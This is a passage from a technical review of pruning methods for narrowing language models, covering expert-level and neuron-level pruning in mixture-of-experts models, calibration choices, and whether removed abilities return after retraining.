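Deeb and Roger did not test any pruning method. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, came closer to pruning by editing individual neurons' output weights. They use a second network to split these weights into interpretable components, then reverse the components related to a concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, and leave the rest of the neuron in place. This addresses entanglement more precisely than deleting the whole neuron would.

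Across eleven concepts, the edited Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about the removed concept with 7.7% of its original accuracy and kept 99.4% of its MMLU score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then retrained it on encyclopedia text about the concept, after filtering out passages that contained the answers. Accuracy rose to 65.4% of the original, compared with 93% to 103% for four other removal methods. The edited version of the smaller Gemma 2 model recovered to 51.5% of its original accuracy.

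Editing the weights directly left less to recover than the other methods did on Llama, but the model still regained more than half of its original accuracy. Some of this may be inference, since an article about Harry Potter can help a model guess facts that the article does not state, while random birthdays do not help it guess other birthdays.

If a general model pruned for Python recovered historical dates after retraining on data that did not contain them, this would clearly show that the dates had survived the pruning.

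A negative result would be harder to interpret, because it could also be due to broken output unless the model still answered questions about Python in the same format. Deeb and Roger add that when facts are hidden separately, recovering one may not recover the others, so even a low recovery rate does not prove that the information is absent.

The choice of retraining text can also hide surviving knowledge, because a pruned model that fails to recover with one kind of text may still recover with another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with the same sentence structure as the removed material restored almost all of it in about 24 steps. Text that resembled the test questions had a noticeably different effect.

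Researchers still need to compare pruned models with models trained on filtered data for skills such as coding or legal reasoning, which the test does not cover.

### The cost of recovery without a baseline

Most researchers who retrain pruned models want to repair the wanted ability. Siam and colleagues did this with the Qwen2.5 models after keep-guided pruning, in which they deleted the feed-forward neurons least specific to maths or code. They fine-tuned the models for two epochs on about 7,000 examples of the same task. After they had removed 35% of the neurons, the results were:

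| Model | Original | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion parameters | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Maths, 1.5 billion | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Code, 7 billion | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Retraining on about 14,000 to 15,000 examples, counting repeats, restored 43% to 59% of the accuracy lost on an ability that the pruning was supposed to spare. On the distractor tasks, Siam and colleagues found that keep-guided pruning changed the models' replies more than random pruning did, which is some evidence of narrowing, but they did not retrain the models on those tasks. They also report no retraining of the models from which they had deleted the most task-specific neurons, so it is unclear how easily maths or code ability would have returned in those models.

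No published study appears to compare how a keep-guided pruned language model and a data-filtered one respond to retraining on the same unwanted domain. The reported numbers of epochs or examples needed for recovery therefore lack a proper baseline. Researchers have made this comparison for models trained to have removable parts, but not for ordinary models pruned after training.

A small model would be enough for this comparison. Marosi and Antal's smallest chess models have 9.7 million parameters, so training a second one on data that leaves out the unwanted skill would take little compute. One could prune a fully trained model of that size to keep only the other skills, then count the tokens each model needs to reach the same score on the missing skill. Pruning the data-filtered model by the same amount would keep the two models the same size.

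## Keeping only one domain's experts in DeepSeek-R1

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, and its router sends each token to only some of them. If medical and legal text go to different experts, a developer can narrow the model by deleting whole experts instead of separating skills neuron by neuron. Researchers first tried this on translation models, where the domains are languages. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2021 that discarded experts specialising in particular languages. Others later pruned NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating among some 200 languages, in the same way.

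In 2022 Chen and colleagues extended the idea to other tasks. Their method trained a model on the wanted task and gradually dropped the experts that contributed least to it, according to *Cluster-Driven Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The experiments used Switch Transformers, an early family of mixture-of-experts models. Few developers can afford such training for today's largest models, so most later methods score the experts once and prune without training.

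One of these later methods tries every set of experts and keeps the set that best reproduces a layer's original output. In a layer with eight experts, there are only 70 ways to keep four. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, plus a shared one, and Dong and colleagues calculate that choosing which half of the 256 to keep this way would take more than 10⁷⁵ trials per layer.

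The large number of experts also makes narrowing more promising. In models with few experts, the router's choices depend mainly on syntax, but many small experts might specialise by subject. Dong and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts by the total weight the router gave them on contest maths, graduate-level science and programming. The top 16 experts per layer were largely different for the three subjects, while the top 128 overlapped more, especially in the early layers.

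### How EASY-EP scores an expert

Dong and colleagues built a keep-guided method, EASY-EP, on this finding. It works as follows:

1. It takes 25 problems from the wanted domain and lets the full model answer them. The problems and the model's own answers together form the calibration data.
2. For each token, it takes every expert that the router chose and multiplies the router's weight g by the length ‖e‖ of the vector that the expert produced.
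3. It multiplies the result by one minus the cosine similarity between h, the token's hidden state before the experts, and h̃, the state after the layer has added their output.
4. It adds up these products over all tokens, which gives expert i the score

   I(E_i) = Σ_t g_{i,t} · ‖e_{i,t}‖ · (1 − cos(h_t, h̃_t))

5. It keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer, the same number in every layer, and deletes the rest.

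The output length matters because an expert with a low router weight can still contribute more than one with a higher weight. An expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.6 to the hidden state, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 9 adds a vector of length 0.9.

The last factor is one minus the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state before and after the experts. Men and colleagues used the same quantity to rank whole layers, but here it is measured for a single token. If the experts barely change the direction of a token's hidden state, with a cosine of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. A token with a cosine of 0.8 has a factor of 0.2, so it counts twenty times as much.

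Both corrections were important. Dong and colleagues kept 64 of the 256 experts and tested the model on AIME 2024, a difficult maths contest for school students. The model solved 2.67% of the problems when they ranked experts by router weight alone, 65.33% when they added only the output length, 70.00% when they added only the token factor, and 72.67% when they added both.

EASY-EP needs only a few calibration examples, one forward pass over them, and no gradients. When Dong and colleagues ranked experts by router weight, five programming problems were enough to identify over 90% of the top 128, and 25 were enough to identify 99%. More than 84% of the top 128 experts were the same across different maths contests.

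### Scores in the wanted domain

In the table below, each EASY-EP score comes from a model pruned for the domain being tested. The last two columns show scores for models that kept a random set of experts.

| Test | Full model | EASY-EP, 128 kept | EASY-EP, 64 kept | Random, 128 kept | Random, 64 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.08 | 79.17 | 72.81 | 8.33 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.67 | 68.33 | 55.10 | 6.67 | 0.00 |
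| HMMT 2025 (maths) | 44.38 | 45.31 | 38.02 | 3.33 | 0.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.32 | 61.11 | 42.51 | 20.96 | 0.00 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 70.91 | 70.12 | 67.47 | 34.95 | 26.09 |
| USMLE (medical licensing) | 92.66 | 91.67 | 26.63 | 57.66 | 0.00 |
| FinanceIQ (finance exams) | 82.10 | 78.80 | 33.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AgentBench-OS (computer tasks) | 40.51 | 37.92 | 27.26 | 7.64 | 0.00 |
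| Average | 67.20 | 66.55 | 45.22 | 17.44 | 3.26 |

Deleting half the experts lowered scores by less than a point on average. It also let the model run on one server with eight graphics processors instead of two servers, and produce about three times as much text per second on the same amount of hardware.

Deleting three quarters of the experts hurt performance on some tests much more than on others. (The eight scores with 64 experts average 45.46, slightly above the figure that Dong and colleagues give.) The model kept 93% of its above-chance score on GPQA but fell to roughly the level of guessing on the medical exam. Even so, 64 experts per layer may be enough for medicine. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a related model that also has 256 experts per layer but does not reason at length before answering, scored 84.57% on the same exam with 64 experts, against 87.51% with all of them. The pruned DeepSeek-R1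 may therefore have scored poorly because it failed to reason its way to an answer, rather than because it lacked medical knowledge.

### Why a score of zero is not narrowing

With only a random quarter of its experts left, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on seven of the eight tests and close to the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. It failed in maths, programming, medicine and finance alike, so the deletion was not selective. The medical and finance exams are multiple choice, so a score of zero is well below guessing and is a sign of broken output. Dong and colleagues report that heavily pruned models wrote nonsense and often failed to name an option.

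Calibrating on the right domain does not prevent this if the scoring rule is poor. When Dong and colleagues kept the 64 experts that the router chose most often in each domain, the model again scored zero on maths, programming, medicine and finance. This may be because ranking by frequency missed some of the ten experts that Su and colleagues found to be essential. A random quarter of all experts would include only two or three of those ten on average. EASY-EP considers output size, so it should be more likely to keep experts that produce extreme values.

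Unsuitable calibration text can also damage the domain it is supposed to protect. Dong and colleagues kept 128 experts and varied only the text used to choose them:

| Calibration text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with the model's own answers | 80.67 | 61.11 | 70.12 |
| The model's own answers only | 77.33 | 59.28 | 70.10 |
| Problems with reference answers | 75.33 | 53.89 | 67.98 |
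| Problems only | 66.00 | 50.90 | 70.81 |
| Pretraining text from the same domain | 29.33 | 38.32 | 66.16 |

(The maths score in the first row differs slightly from the main result of 79.17.) Experts selected using ordinary text about maths could not support the model's maths, which depended on the experts active while it worked through a problem in its own style. The "maths experts" are therefore partly experts in a style of writing, and a model calibrated on textbook text may lose both maths and programming without becoming any narrower. Performance on science questions depended much less on the choice of text.

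### Deleting maths experts and keeping only maths experts

Dong and colleagues tested ability outside the calibration domain in two ways, and the results look contradictory at first. In one experiment, they deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for only one of the three subjects. Removing the maths-only experts lowered the AIME (maths) score from 77.08% to 67.33%, while GPQA (science) fell by less than two points and LiveCodeBench (programming) rose by about two. Removing the science-only experts lowered GPQA from 70.91% to 59.09% and left the maths and programming scores nearly unchanged.

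Dong and colleagues conclude that domain-specific experts are critical to their own domain and redundant for others, but the results support the second claim better than the first. Without its maths-only experts, the model retained 87% of its maths score, and without its science-only experts it retained 74% of its above-chance science score. When they used EASY-EP scores instead of router weights to choose the experts, the model retained 94% of its maths score.

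This experiment deleted relatively few experts. If the top halves for the three subjects were independent of each other, an average of 256 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 32 experts per layer would be in the top half for maths only. Any overlap beyond chance makes that number smaller. Most of the top experts for maths also rank highly for another subject, and the experiment kept all of those.

In the other experiment, they kept only the best 128 experts for one subject and tested the model on all three subjects. The table gives retained shares in brackets. For comparison, it also includes two models of the same size, one with experts chosen for all six domains together and one with a random half of the experts.

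| Experts kept | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half for maths | 80.67 (105%) | 46.11 (73%) | 46.91 (48%) |
| Best half for programming | 38.00 (49%) | 61.11 (97%) | 39.90 (32%) |
| Best half for science | 64.64 (84%) | 53.59 (85%) | 70.12 (98%) |
| Best half for all six domains | 75.94 (99%) | 57.63 (91%) | 70.36 (99%) |
| Random half | 8.33 (11%) | 20.96 (33%) | 34.95 (22%) |

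Guessing scores 25% on GPQA, so the maths model keeps (46.91 − 25) / (70.91 − 25), or 48%, of the full model's above-chance score. Dense models pruned with D-Pruner or MixCal lost no more of their general ability than of their ability in the domain they were meant to keep. Removing experts from DeepSeek-R1 leaves performance in the wanted domain almost intact but reduces performance in the others, especially when the wanted domain is programming.

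The model pruned for all six domains shows that half the experts are enough for maths, programming and science together. The maths model therefore lost its science ability because EASY-EP kept experts needed for maths in place of experts needed for science, not because it had too few experts for both. This is good evidence that keep-guided pruning can be selective.

That selectivity is limited, because many of the experts that maths needs are also useful for programming. Keeping the experts chosen for maths preserved 73% of programming performance, while keeping a random half preserved only 33%. Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning removed experts with domain knowledge but spared those involved in core reasoning.

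The results of the two experiments are consistent because each deleted different experts. Keeping only the half of the experts ranked highest for maths deletes the rest, including those that science shares with programming, whereas deleting the maths-only experts leaves every shared expert in place. A developer who wants to remove one hazardous subject can therefore expect little from deleting only the experts specific to it, at least in DeepSeek-R1. Keeping only the experts for a wanted domain removes more, but about a third to five sixths of the other abilities remained in these tests.

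Some of the loss could still come from the format of the answers. EASY-EP chose the programming experts using programming problems and their solutions, and a model pruned that way may have trouble ending a science answer with an option letter. Dong and colleagues did not separate wrong off-domain replies from unusable ones, so the scores may overstate the loss of knowledge.

### Models pruned for biomedicine

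A larger comparison gives a more extreme result. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, pruned four newer models for biomedicine. They used 128 examples of biomedical tasks as calibration data and compared six ways of choosing experts, including EASY-EP. The models have between 32 and 256 experts per layer. After EASY-EP had deleted half the experts of Qwen3.6, the model with 256, its average score on medical questions was slightly higher than the original's. Its scores on general tests were:

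| Experts kept in Qwen3.6 | Following instructions | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.4% | 88.0% | 97.0% | 81.4% |
| Half, by EASY-EP | 74.6% | 77.8% | 8.3% | 71.9% |
| Half, by output size | 77.6% | 86.2% | 78.0% | 68.0% |
| Half, at random | 58.1% | 17.8% | 21.7% | 53.0% |

EASY-EP removed nearly all of the model's ability to write short Python functions, which HumanEval tests. The pruned model kept 9% of its coding score, 88% of its grade-school maths score and 83% of its above-chance score on MMLU (which includes some medical subjects). The other three models scored between 81.7% and 93.9% on HumanEval before EASY-EP and less than 1.5% after it.

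Broken output is unlikely to explain Qwen3.6's loss of coding ability, because the pruned model can still write out correct solutions to most maths problems. Random pruning damaged everything except coding more than pruning guided by medical examples did, so the medical examples must have led to the deletion of experts that coding needed. The pruned model might still understand programs and only fail to write valid Python, a possibility that HumanEval cannot test.

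The scoring rule also affected which abilities disappeared. EAN, the rule in the table's third row, adds up the size of each expert's outputs and ignores the router's weights. It used the same medical examples but kept 78% accuracy on HumanEval. In Qwen3.6, it shared up to 65% of its chosen experts with the other data-driven rules, so exchanging about a third of the experts was enough to restore most of the coding ability. On medical questions, however, EAN scored well below EASY-EP on average across the four models. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute this to EAN keeping general-purpose experts instead of medical ones.

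DeepSeek-R1 kept 73% of its programming score after pruning for maths, far more than these models kept of their coding after pruning for biomedicine. The calibration text may explain the difference. Worked solutions to contest problems contain symbols and step-by-step logic, as programs do, while biomedical questions and abstracts contain little that resembles code. The models and coding tests also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

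### When domains compete for space

Yamaguchi and colleagues then used a mixture of biomedical and general examples to choose Qwen3.6's experts. They report general ability as a share of the original model's raw scores, averaged over the four tests above.

| Experts kept | Calibration data | Medical questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Biomedical | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Half | Biomedical and general | 83.3% | 91.5% |
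| A quarter | Biomedical | 66.5% | 38.7% |
| A quarter | Biomedical and general | 56.3% | 59.7% |

With half the experts kept, adding general examples to the calibration data restored most of the lost general ability and barely lowered medical performance. As in DeepSeek-R1, the model had enough capacity for both, and the narrowing came from the choice of experts. With only a quarter kept, protecting general ability lowered the medical score by ten points. The model no longer had enough capacity for both domains, although results at this size varied considerably between calibration samples.

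A developer who wants a narrow model may have to prune more than memory limits alone would require, because moderate pruning can leave much of the model's unrelated ability intact. But heavier pruning also puts performance in the wanted domain at risk, because experts trained in the usual way perform poorly when only a very small subset is kept. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained theirs differently for this reason.

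### Calibrating on one general corpus

Pruning can also remove a model's coding ability when nobody is trying to narrow the model. Hu and colleagues pruned Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer, with the method that tries every set of experts. They calibrated on C4, the web text that D-Pruner also uses. The model scored 82.31% on HumanEval with six experts left in each layer, but only 1.22% with four. Its GSM8K score fell only from 28.73% to 22.37%, and with four experts it retained 58% of the intact model's above-chance score on MMLU.

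Hu and colleagues call this "functional collapse". They argue that web text favours generalist experts, which are moderately useful on most tokens, over specialists that web text rarely activates. Their alternative, Mosaic Pruning, tries to keep a varied set:

1. It keeps a core of experts that together best reproduce the layer's output.
2. It sorts the tokens of a mixed calibration set into clusters with similar hidden states, which stand in for domains.
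3. It measures how well each remaining expert, acting alone, reproduces the layer's output in each cluster, and groups experts that do well and badly on the same clusters.
4. From each group it keeps the expert whose activity is most concentrated on particular tokens.

The concentration score in the last step compares an expert's activity with an even spread over all tokens. An expert that is equally active on every token scores 0, while one that is equally active on an eighth of the tokens and inactive on the rest scores log₂ 8 = 3.

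Mosaic Pruning kept Mixtral's HumanEval score at 71.34% with four experts per layer, but the GSM8K score was only 28.35%. Keeping one specialist from a group of similar experts may therefore be enough to preserve a skill that generic pruning would delete. Narrowing a model to one domain has the opposite goal, but the result suggests that a developer could try leaving out the groups that serve an unwanted domain.

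It is less certain that the single corpus caused the collapse. When Hu and colleagues gave the older method the same mixed calibration data, the average score of Mixtral with six experts left hardly changed on seven general tests (72.73% to 72.79%). For Qwen1.5-MoE, a model with 60 experts per layer, the average fell from 55.11% to 49.47%. They did not report maths or coding scores for the older method with mixed data, so it is unclear whether changing the data alone would have preserved Mixtral's coding ability.

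Some of their measurements are also hard to interpret. Deleting ten random experts from Qwen1.5-MoE raised its MMLU score from 37.44% to 54.38%, which suggests that the form of the intact model's answers had lowered its score. Mixtral with six experts scored 82.31% on HumanEval but only 14.00% on MBPP, although both benchmarks involve writing short Python functions. Hu and colleagues give no coding or maths scores for the unpruned models, so readers cannot calculate what share of those scores the pruned models retained.

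Guo and colleagues ran a small test of calibrating the pruning on one subject and testing the model on another. Their method, C-Prune, groups similar experts within each layer and then deletes redundant groups across the whole model. In their main version, the pruned model scored 40% on high-school maths and 53% on high-school computer science. The maths score was 29% when they pruned for code instead, and the computer science score was 39% when they pruned for maths. Guessing gives 25%, so the mismatched models kept about a quarter of the main version's above-chance score in maths and about half in computer science. Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, report that C-Prune does notably well in medicine.

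### Fluent answers with more errors

A pruned model can become less reliable even when its scores on standard tests hardly change. Yamaguchi and colleagues asked their biomedical models to summarise research and had three language models check the summaries against the sources. After EASY-EP removed half of Nemotron 3's experts, the share of summaries with unsupported claims on one test rose from 20.1% to 44.7%. The score on a standard measure of similarity to a reference summary fell only slightly, from 0.845 to 0.838.

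Models with fewer experts became unreliable sooner. GPT-OSS, which has 32 experts per layer, kept 96.9% of its performance on biomedical writing tasks after half its experts were removed. But on the same summarisation test, its rate of unsupported summaries rose from 10.5% with three eighths of the experts removed to 17.3% with half removed.

Errors increased earlier outside biomedicine. On news articles, GPT-OSS's rate of unsupported summaries, averaged over the pruning methods, rose from 1.3% to 11.1% after it had lost three eighths of its experts. Qwen3.6 tolerated more pruning, but its rate had risen from 2.7% to 12.2% by the time it had lost five eighths. A pruned model can therefore answer off-domain questions confidently but wrongly, so a hospital could not rely on it to fail visibly when somebody asks about another subject.

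Some comparisons can make a damaged model look better than it is. When Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted three quarters of Qwen3.6's experts with EASY-EP, its summaries of scientific papers shrank from an average of 205 words to 97, so they contained fewer claims to get wrong and left out more of the source. In direct comparisons with the intact model's summaries, judges found more unsupported content in the pruned model's summary only 20% of the time, down from 51% when half the experts remained. But when summaries were judged on their own, the shorter ones were more often unfaithful (17.9% against 11.9%).

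The judging has limits. Three human annotators checked 30 summaries, and their judgements matched those of the language models well on severe damage but hardly at all on lightly pruned models. One summary from a model that had lost a quarter of its experts gave a concentration in milligrams instead of nanograms per millilitre, a millionfold error. Only one of the three judges marked it as unfaithful.

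### What retraining might restore

Dong and colleagues leave further training of their pruned models to future work, and Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided it to study pruning by itself. Qwen3.6's near-total loss of coding ability would be a good case for testing whether further training restores what was lost, with a data-filtered model for comparison.

Such a test could also restore the deleted experts a few at a time to measure how many are needed for coding ability to return, and whether medical ability changes as experts are restored. If a handful were enough, coding ability would depend on a small, removable set of experts. The remaining experts would still mix subjects internally, however, because each contains many neurons and expert pruning must keep or delete all of them.

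## Removing single neurons inside experts

In current mixture-of-experts models, an expert typically contains 500 to 1,500 neurons, which may serve different subjects. Two studies from 2026 therefore rank and delete neurons individually. Both report that deleting a small share of them can bring maths or coding scores close to zero. These low scores may not mean the deletion was precise, because a model can also fail at maths when it has lost something it needs for writing out an answer.

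### Fisher importance

He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, score a neuron by how sharply the loss responds to small changes in its weights. They run 128 examples through the model, compute the slope of the loss for every weight, square the slopes and average them over the examples:

F(n) = (1/d) · average of Σ (∂L/∂θ_i)², summed over the weights i of neuron n

Here d is the length of the hidden state. The score estimates Fisher information, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when a weight changes slightly.

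The Fisher score differs in two ways from the gradient estimate that Michaud and colleagues used. First, it squares the slopes before averaging them, so slopes of +2 on one example and −2 on another give 4 instead of cancelling to zero. Second, it doesn't directly use the size of the weight. A weight of 0.01 with a slope of 2 scores 4, while a weight of 1 with a slope of 0.5 scores only 0.25, although deleting the second should change the loss far more (by about 0.5, against 0.02). A high Fisher score therefore indicates that a neuron is sensitive, but only a deletion test can show how much the model depends on it.

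### Twelve neurons and a collapse in maths

He et al. ranked the expert neurons of Qwen1.5-MoE using GSM8K training problems and set the top 12 to zero. They give the total number of expert neurons as 1.35 million in the main text but 2.03 million in the appendix. The appendix figure matches the model's 24 layers of 60 experts with 1,408 neurons each.

| Test | Original | Without the 12 neurons | Retained share |
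|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.9% | 0.8% | 2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 13.0% | 1.1% | 8% |
| HumanEval | 32.6% | 4.3% | 13% |
| MBPP | 24.6% | 17.0% | 69% |
| MMLU | 59.3% | 53.4% | 83% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 59.3% | 57.4% | 94% |

The model lost nearly all its maths ability but kept most of the factual knowledge that MMLU and C-Eval test. However, its GSM8K replies were mostly broken. He et al. sorted all 1,319 replies by type and found that the share with real multi-step reasoning fell from 60.0% to 4.2%. The damaged model copied the question in 31.1% of its replies, sometimes cutting it short or changing the names, and wrote nothing in 7.5%. Most of the rest were fragments or garbled text. The ten correct answers were numbers that happened to appear in the copied question.

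The 12 neurons are also unusually active, with average outputs 7 to 450 times that of the median neuron. Such extreme values help to maintain an attention sink, which is the tendency of attention heads to attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. Removing the neurons reduced the first token's share of attention in the middle layers from 32–44% to 7–18%. He et al. argue that long replies depend on this sink, but one-letter answers hardly do. The ten experts whose removal crippled DeepSeek-R1 also produced extreme values.

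The explanation is plausible but incomplete. MBPP requires working code just as HumanEval does, yet the model kept 69% of its MBPP score. He et al. also did not delete a matched set of other highly active neurons, so they cannot tell whether these 12 are special or whether deleting any 12 highly active neurons would have a similar effect.

### Halving every expert

The Fisher-MoE compression method deletes the lowest-scoring half of the expert neurons. The simplest version keeps every expert at half its width and leaves the router unchanged. This cut Qwen1.5-MoE's memory from 26.7 to 15.1 gigabytes and let it process 21% more text per second. Deleting half the experts instead saves about as much memory but doesn't reduce the computation per token, because the router still picks four full-sized experts.

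For their main results, He and colleagues calibrated a separate model for each kind of test. In an experiment more useful for narrowing, they calibrated on GSM8K alone and then tested the model on everything else. For both pruned models below, they removed half the expert weights, using Fisher scores from the same examples to choose which ones.

| Test | Original | Half the neurons in each expert | Half the experts |
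|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.9% | 35.0% (97%) | 18.0% (50%) |
| MATH | 13.0% | 4.7% (36%) | 0.7% (5%) |
| HumanEval | 32.6% | 5.5% (17%) | 7.3% (22%) |
| MBPP | 24.6% | 5.6% (23%) | 4.3% (17%) |
| MMLU | 59.3% | 48.1% (67%) | 36.5% (34%) |
| C-Eval | 59.3% | 50.6% (75%) | 40.2% (44%) |

Pruning single neurons preserved the target ability much better, but it still removed about four fifths of the maths model's coding ability. The model's smaller size does not explain that loss, since a model of the same size calibrated on coding problems kept 65% of its HumanEval score. The maths model also kept at least two thirds of its exam knowledge. It lost most of its ability in competition maths, so it had narrowed to easy word problems more than to mathematics in general.

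After fine-tuning on maths, a half-size model scored 52.0% on GSM8K, slightly above the 50.8% of a full-sized model with the same training. This version of Fisher-MoE ranks neurons across the whole model, so some experts lose more neurons than others. He and colleagues did not report how the training affected coding or general knowledge.

Their results for reasoning models are harder to trust. Deleting half the expert neurons of Qwen3-30B raised its score on the 2025 AIME contest from 33.3% to 60.0%, which they attribute to removing unwanted behaviors such as unfinished reasoning. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 73.3% for the intact model on the same contest. The first test setup probably lowered the intact model's score, perhaps by limiting the length of replies. When Zhou and colleagues applied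 Fisher pruning themselves, using GSM8K as calibration data, the model solved none of the AIME problems.

They ran the same method on Qwen3.6 with two calibration sets. Calibrating on GSM8K maths problems kept 90% of the model's GSM8K score and 16% of its HumanEval score. Calibrating on MBPP coding problems kept 66% of the GSM8K score and 68% of the HumanEval score. The calibration text clearly affects which abilities survive, but the effect follows subject less clearly, since on competition maths the model calibrated on code kept 40% of its score and the one calibrated on maths kept only 34%.

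### How RAMP ranks neurons by domain

Zhou and colleagues use a simpler score that needs no gradients, Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP). When the router gives an expert the weight p and a neuron in it has the output a, the neuron adds the vector p·a·w to the hidden state, where w is its row in W_d. RAMP combines the lengths of these vectors over all the tokens in a domain's text:

I(n) = √( Σ_t (p_t · a_t)² ) · ‖w‖

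A neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 that adds a vector of length 2 on one token, a vector of length 1 on another, and nothing on the rest scores √(4 + 1), or about 2.24. The score grows with the number of tokens that reach the expert, so a neuron can rank highly for medicine partly because the router sends its expert a lot of medical text.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to six models and nine sets of text. Chat, maths, medicine and Chinese each had one set of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, while code had only free text. Two samples from the same set shared 58% to 74% of their top 6.25% of neurons. Samples from different sets shared 15% to 24%, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. Most of this difference remained when they counted only tokens that occur in every set, so vocabulary alone does not explain it.

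Which neurons rank highest for a subject also depends heavily on the format of the text. The free-text and multiple-choice sets for the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons, averaged over several selection sizes. Some of a model's "medical neurons" are therefore neurons for answering medical questions with a letter, and a developer who deletes them may remove the model's ability to answer in that format but leave much of its medical knowledge.

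### Whole experts or single neurons

A domain's important neurons are concentrated in some experts. Between 42% and 74% of a domain's most important neurons (the top 6.25%) were in 10% of the experts. This explains why deleting whole experts can narrow a model, as it did with DeepSeek-R1, and why it also deletes neurons that other domains use.

Zhou and colleagues built a pruning method on RAMP scores, but they designed it to preserve eleven domains at once. They compared it with REAP, which removes the experts with the smallest average output. When they removed a quarter of the neurons or experts from GLM-4.7-Flash, neuron pruning averaged 71.9% on eleven tests and REAP averaged 69.0%. When they removed half from Qwen3-30B, neuron pruning averaged 52.7% and REAP averaged 60.8%. The neuron-pruned Qwen3-30B scored 0.6% on HumanEval, compared with 87.8% for the REAP version, but it did better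 on MMLU, scoring 73.3% compared with 50.2%.

REAP's calibration data include code, so the two methods differ in more than what they delete. When Zhou and colleagues calibrated their method on free-text sets alone, its HumanEval score rose from 0.6% to 63.4%, but its multiple-choice performance dropped from 91% to 80% of the original. The choice of calibration text can evidently matter more than whether neurons or whole experts are removed. *TENP* (2026) keeps the most important experts whole and prunes neurons inside the rest. When it removed 40% of the expert weights, keeping 20% to 30% of the experts whole worked best.

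### Deleting a domain's top tenth

To test whether a model needs the neurons that RAMP ranks highest, Zhou and colleagues zeroed the top 10% for one set of text in every layer and gave the model tests from the matching domain. They compared this with deleting the 10% that matter least across all domains and with deleting a random 10%. These are the results for Qwen3.6:

| Test | Intact | Least important 10% deleted | Random 10% deleted | Top 10% for free text deleted | Top 10% for multiple choice deleted |
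|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 0.0% | – |
| MBPP | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87.6% | 0.4% | – |
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| C-Eval | 83.6% | 83.8% | 83.2% | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| PubMedQA | 76.4% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 63.4% | 38.4% |

(The column for the least important neurons appears to use the better of two scoring rules for each test, which makes little difference here.) The other five models lost their coding and maths abilities just as completely. Deleting a random tenth of the neurons never lowered any of the six models' scores by more than 16 points on any test.

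The comparison shows that the damage depended on which tenth of the neurons was removed. It does not show that the damage was confined to one domain, because Zhou and colleagues report each damaged model's scores only on the tests that match the deleted set. The model without its top code neurons may also have lost maths ability. The deleted set included neurons that rank highly for several domains, and judging by the overlaps at other sizes, the top tenth for code probably contains a fifth to a quarter of the top tenth for maths.

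Neither control addresses this, because the least important neurons exclude the generally indispensable ones by design, and a random tenth includes only about one in ten of them. A set chosen for large contributions to code probably contains many, including the kind of outliers that He and colleagues found. Random deletion can also bring scores close to zero, as it did in DeepSeek-R1. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a random quarter of Qwen3-30B's expert neurons, its HumanEval, MBPP and MATH-500 scores all fell to 0.6% or less.

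The simplest remedy would be to run every test on every pruned model. A stricter experiment would delete only the neurons that rank highly for code and nothing else. Such neurons make up about 28% to 40% of a set's top neurons when the sets contain 6.25% of the total.

### Needed for an ability or storing it

If deleting part of a model destroys an ability, that shows the ability depends on the part, but it doesn't show that the ability was stored there. For example, a model that can no longer write coherent sentences will fail written maths problems even if its weights still encode arithmetic.

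The evidence suggests that the 12 neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE are necessary for maths but don't store the skill. Each neuron has three lists of 2,048 weights, so together they hold about 74,000 of the model's 14.3 billion weights, which is very little room for a skill as broad as maths. Deleting them also damaged coding and left the model's replies broken. Nothing else in the model changed, so putting the 12 neurons back would restore its maths completely. The remaining weights must therefore still contain everything else that maths requires.

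The effect of deleting the top tenth of neurons is harder to interpret. In Qwen3.6, a tenth of the expert neurons contains about 3.2 billion weights, which could store a lot of what the model knows about programming. But all the coding and maths tests required written answers, and Zhou and colleagues do not describe what the damaged models wrote. The multiple-choice results suggest that much of the loss concerns format. Qwen3.6 kept 88% of its above-chance score on C-Eval after losing its top neurons for free Chinese text, but 26% after losing its top neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions. In three other models, however, either deletion brought the Chinese scores close to guessing.

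Multiple-choice maths questions would be an easy further check. If a damaged model still gave the right option the highest probability, it would have kept its knowledge of maths after losing the ability to write solutions. He and colleagues report only an overall MMLU score, although the test includes several maths subjects.

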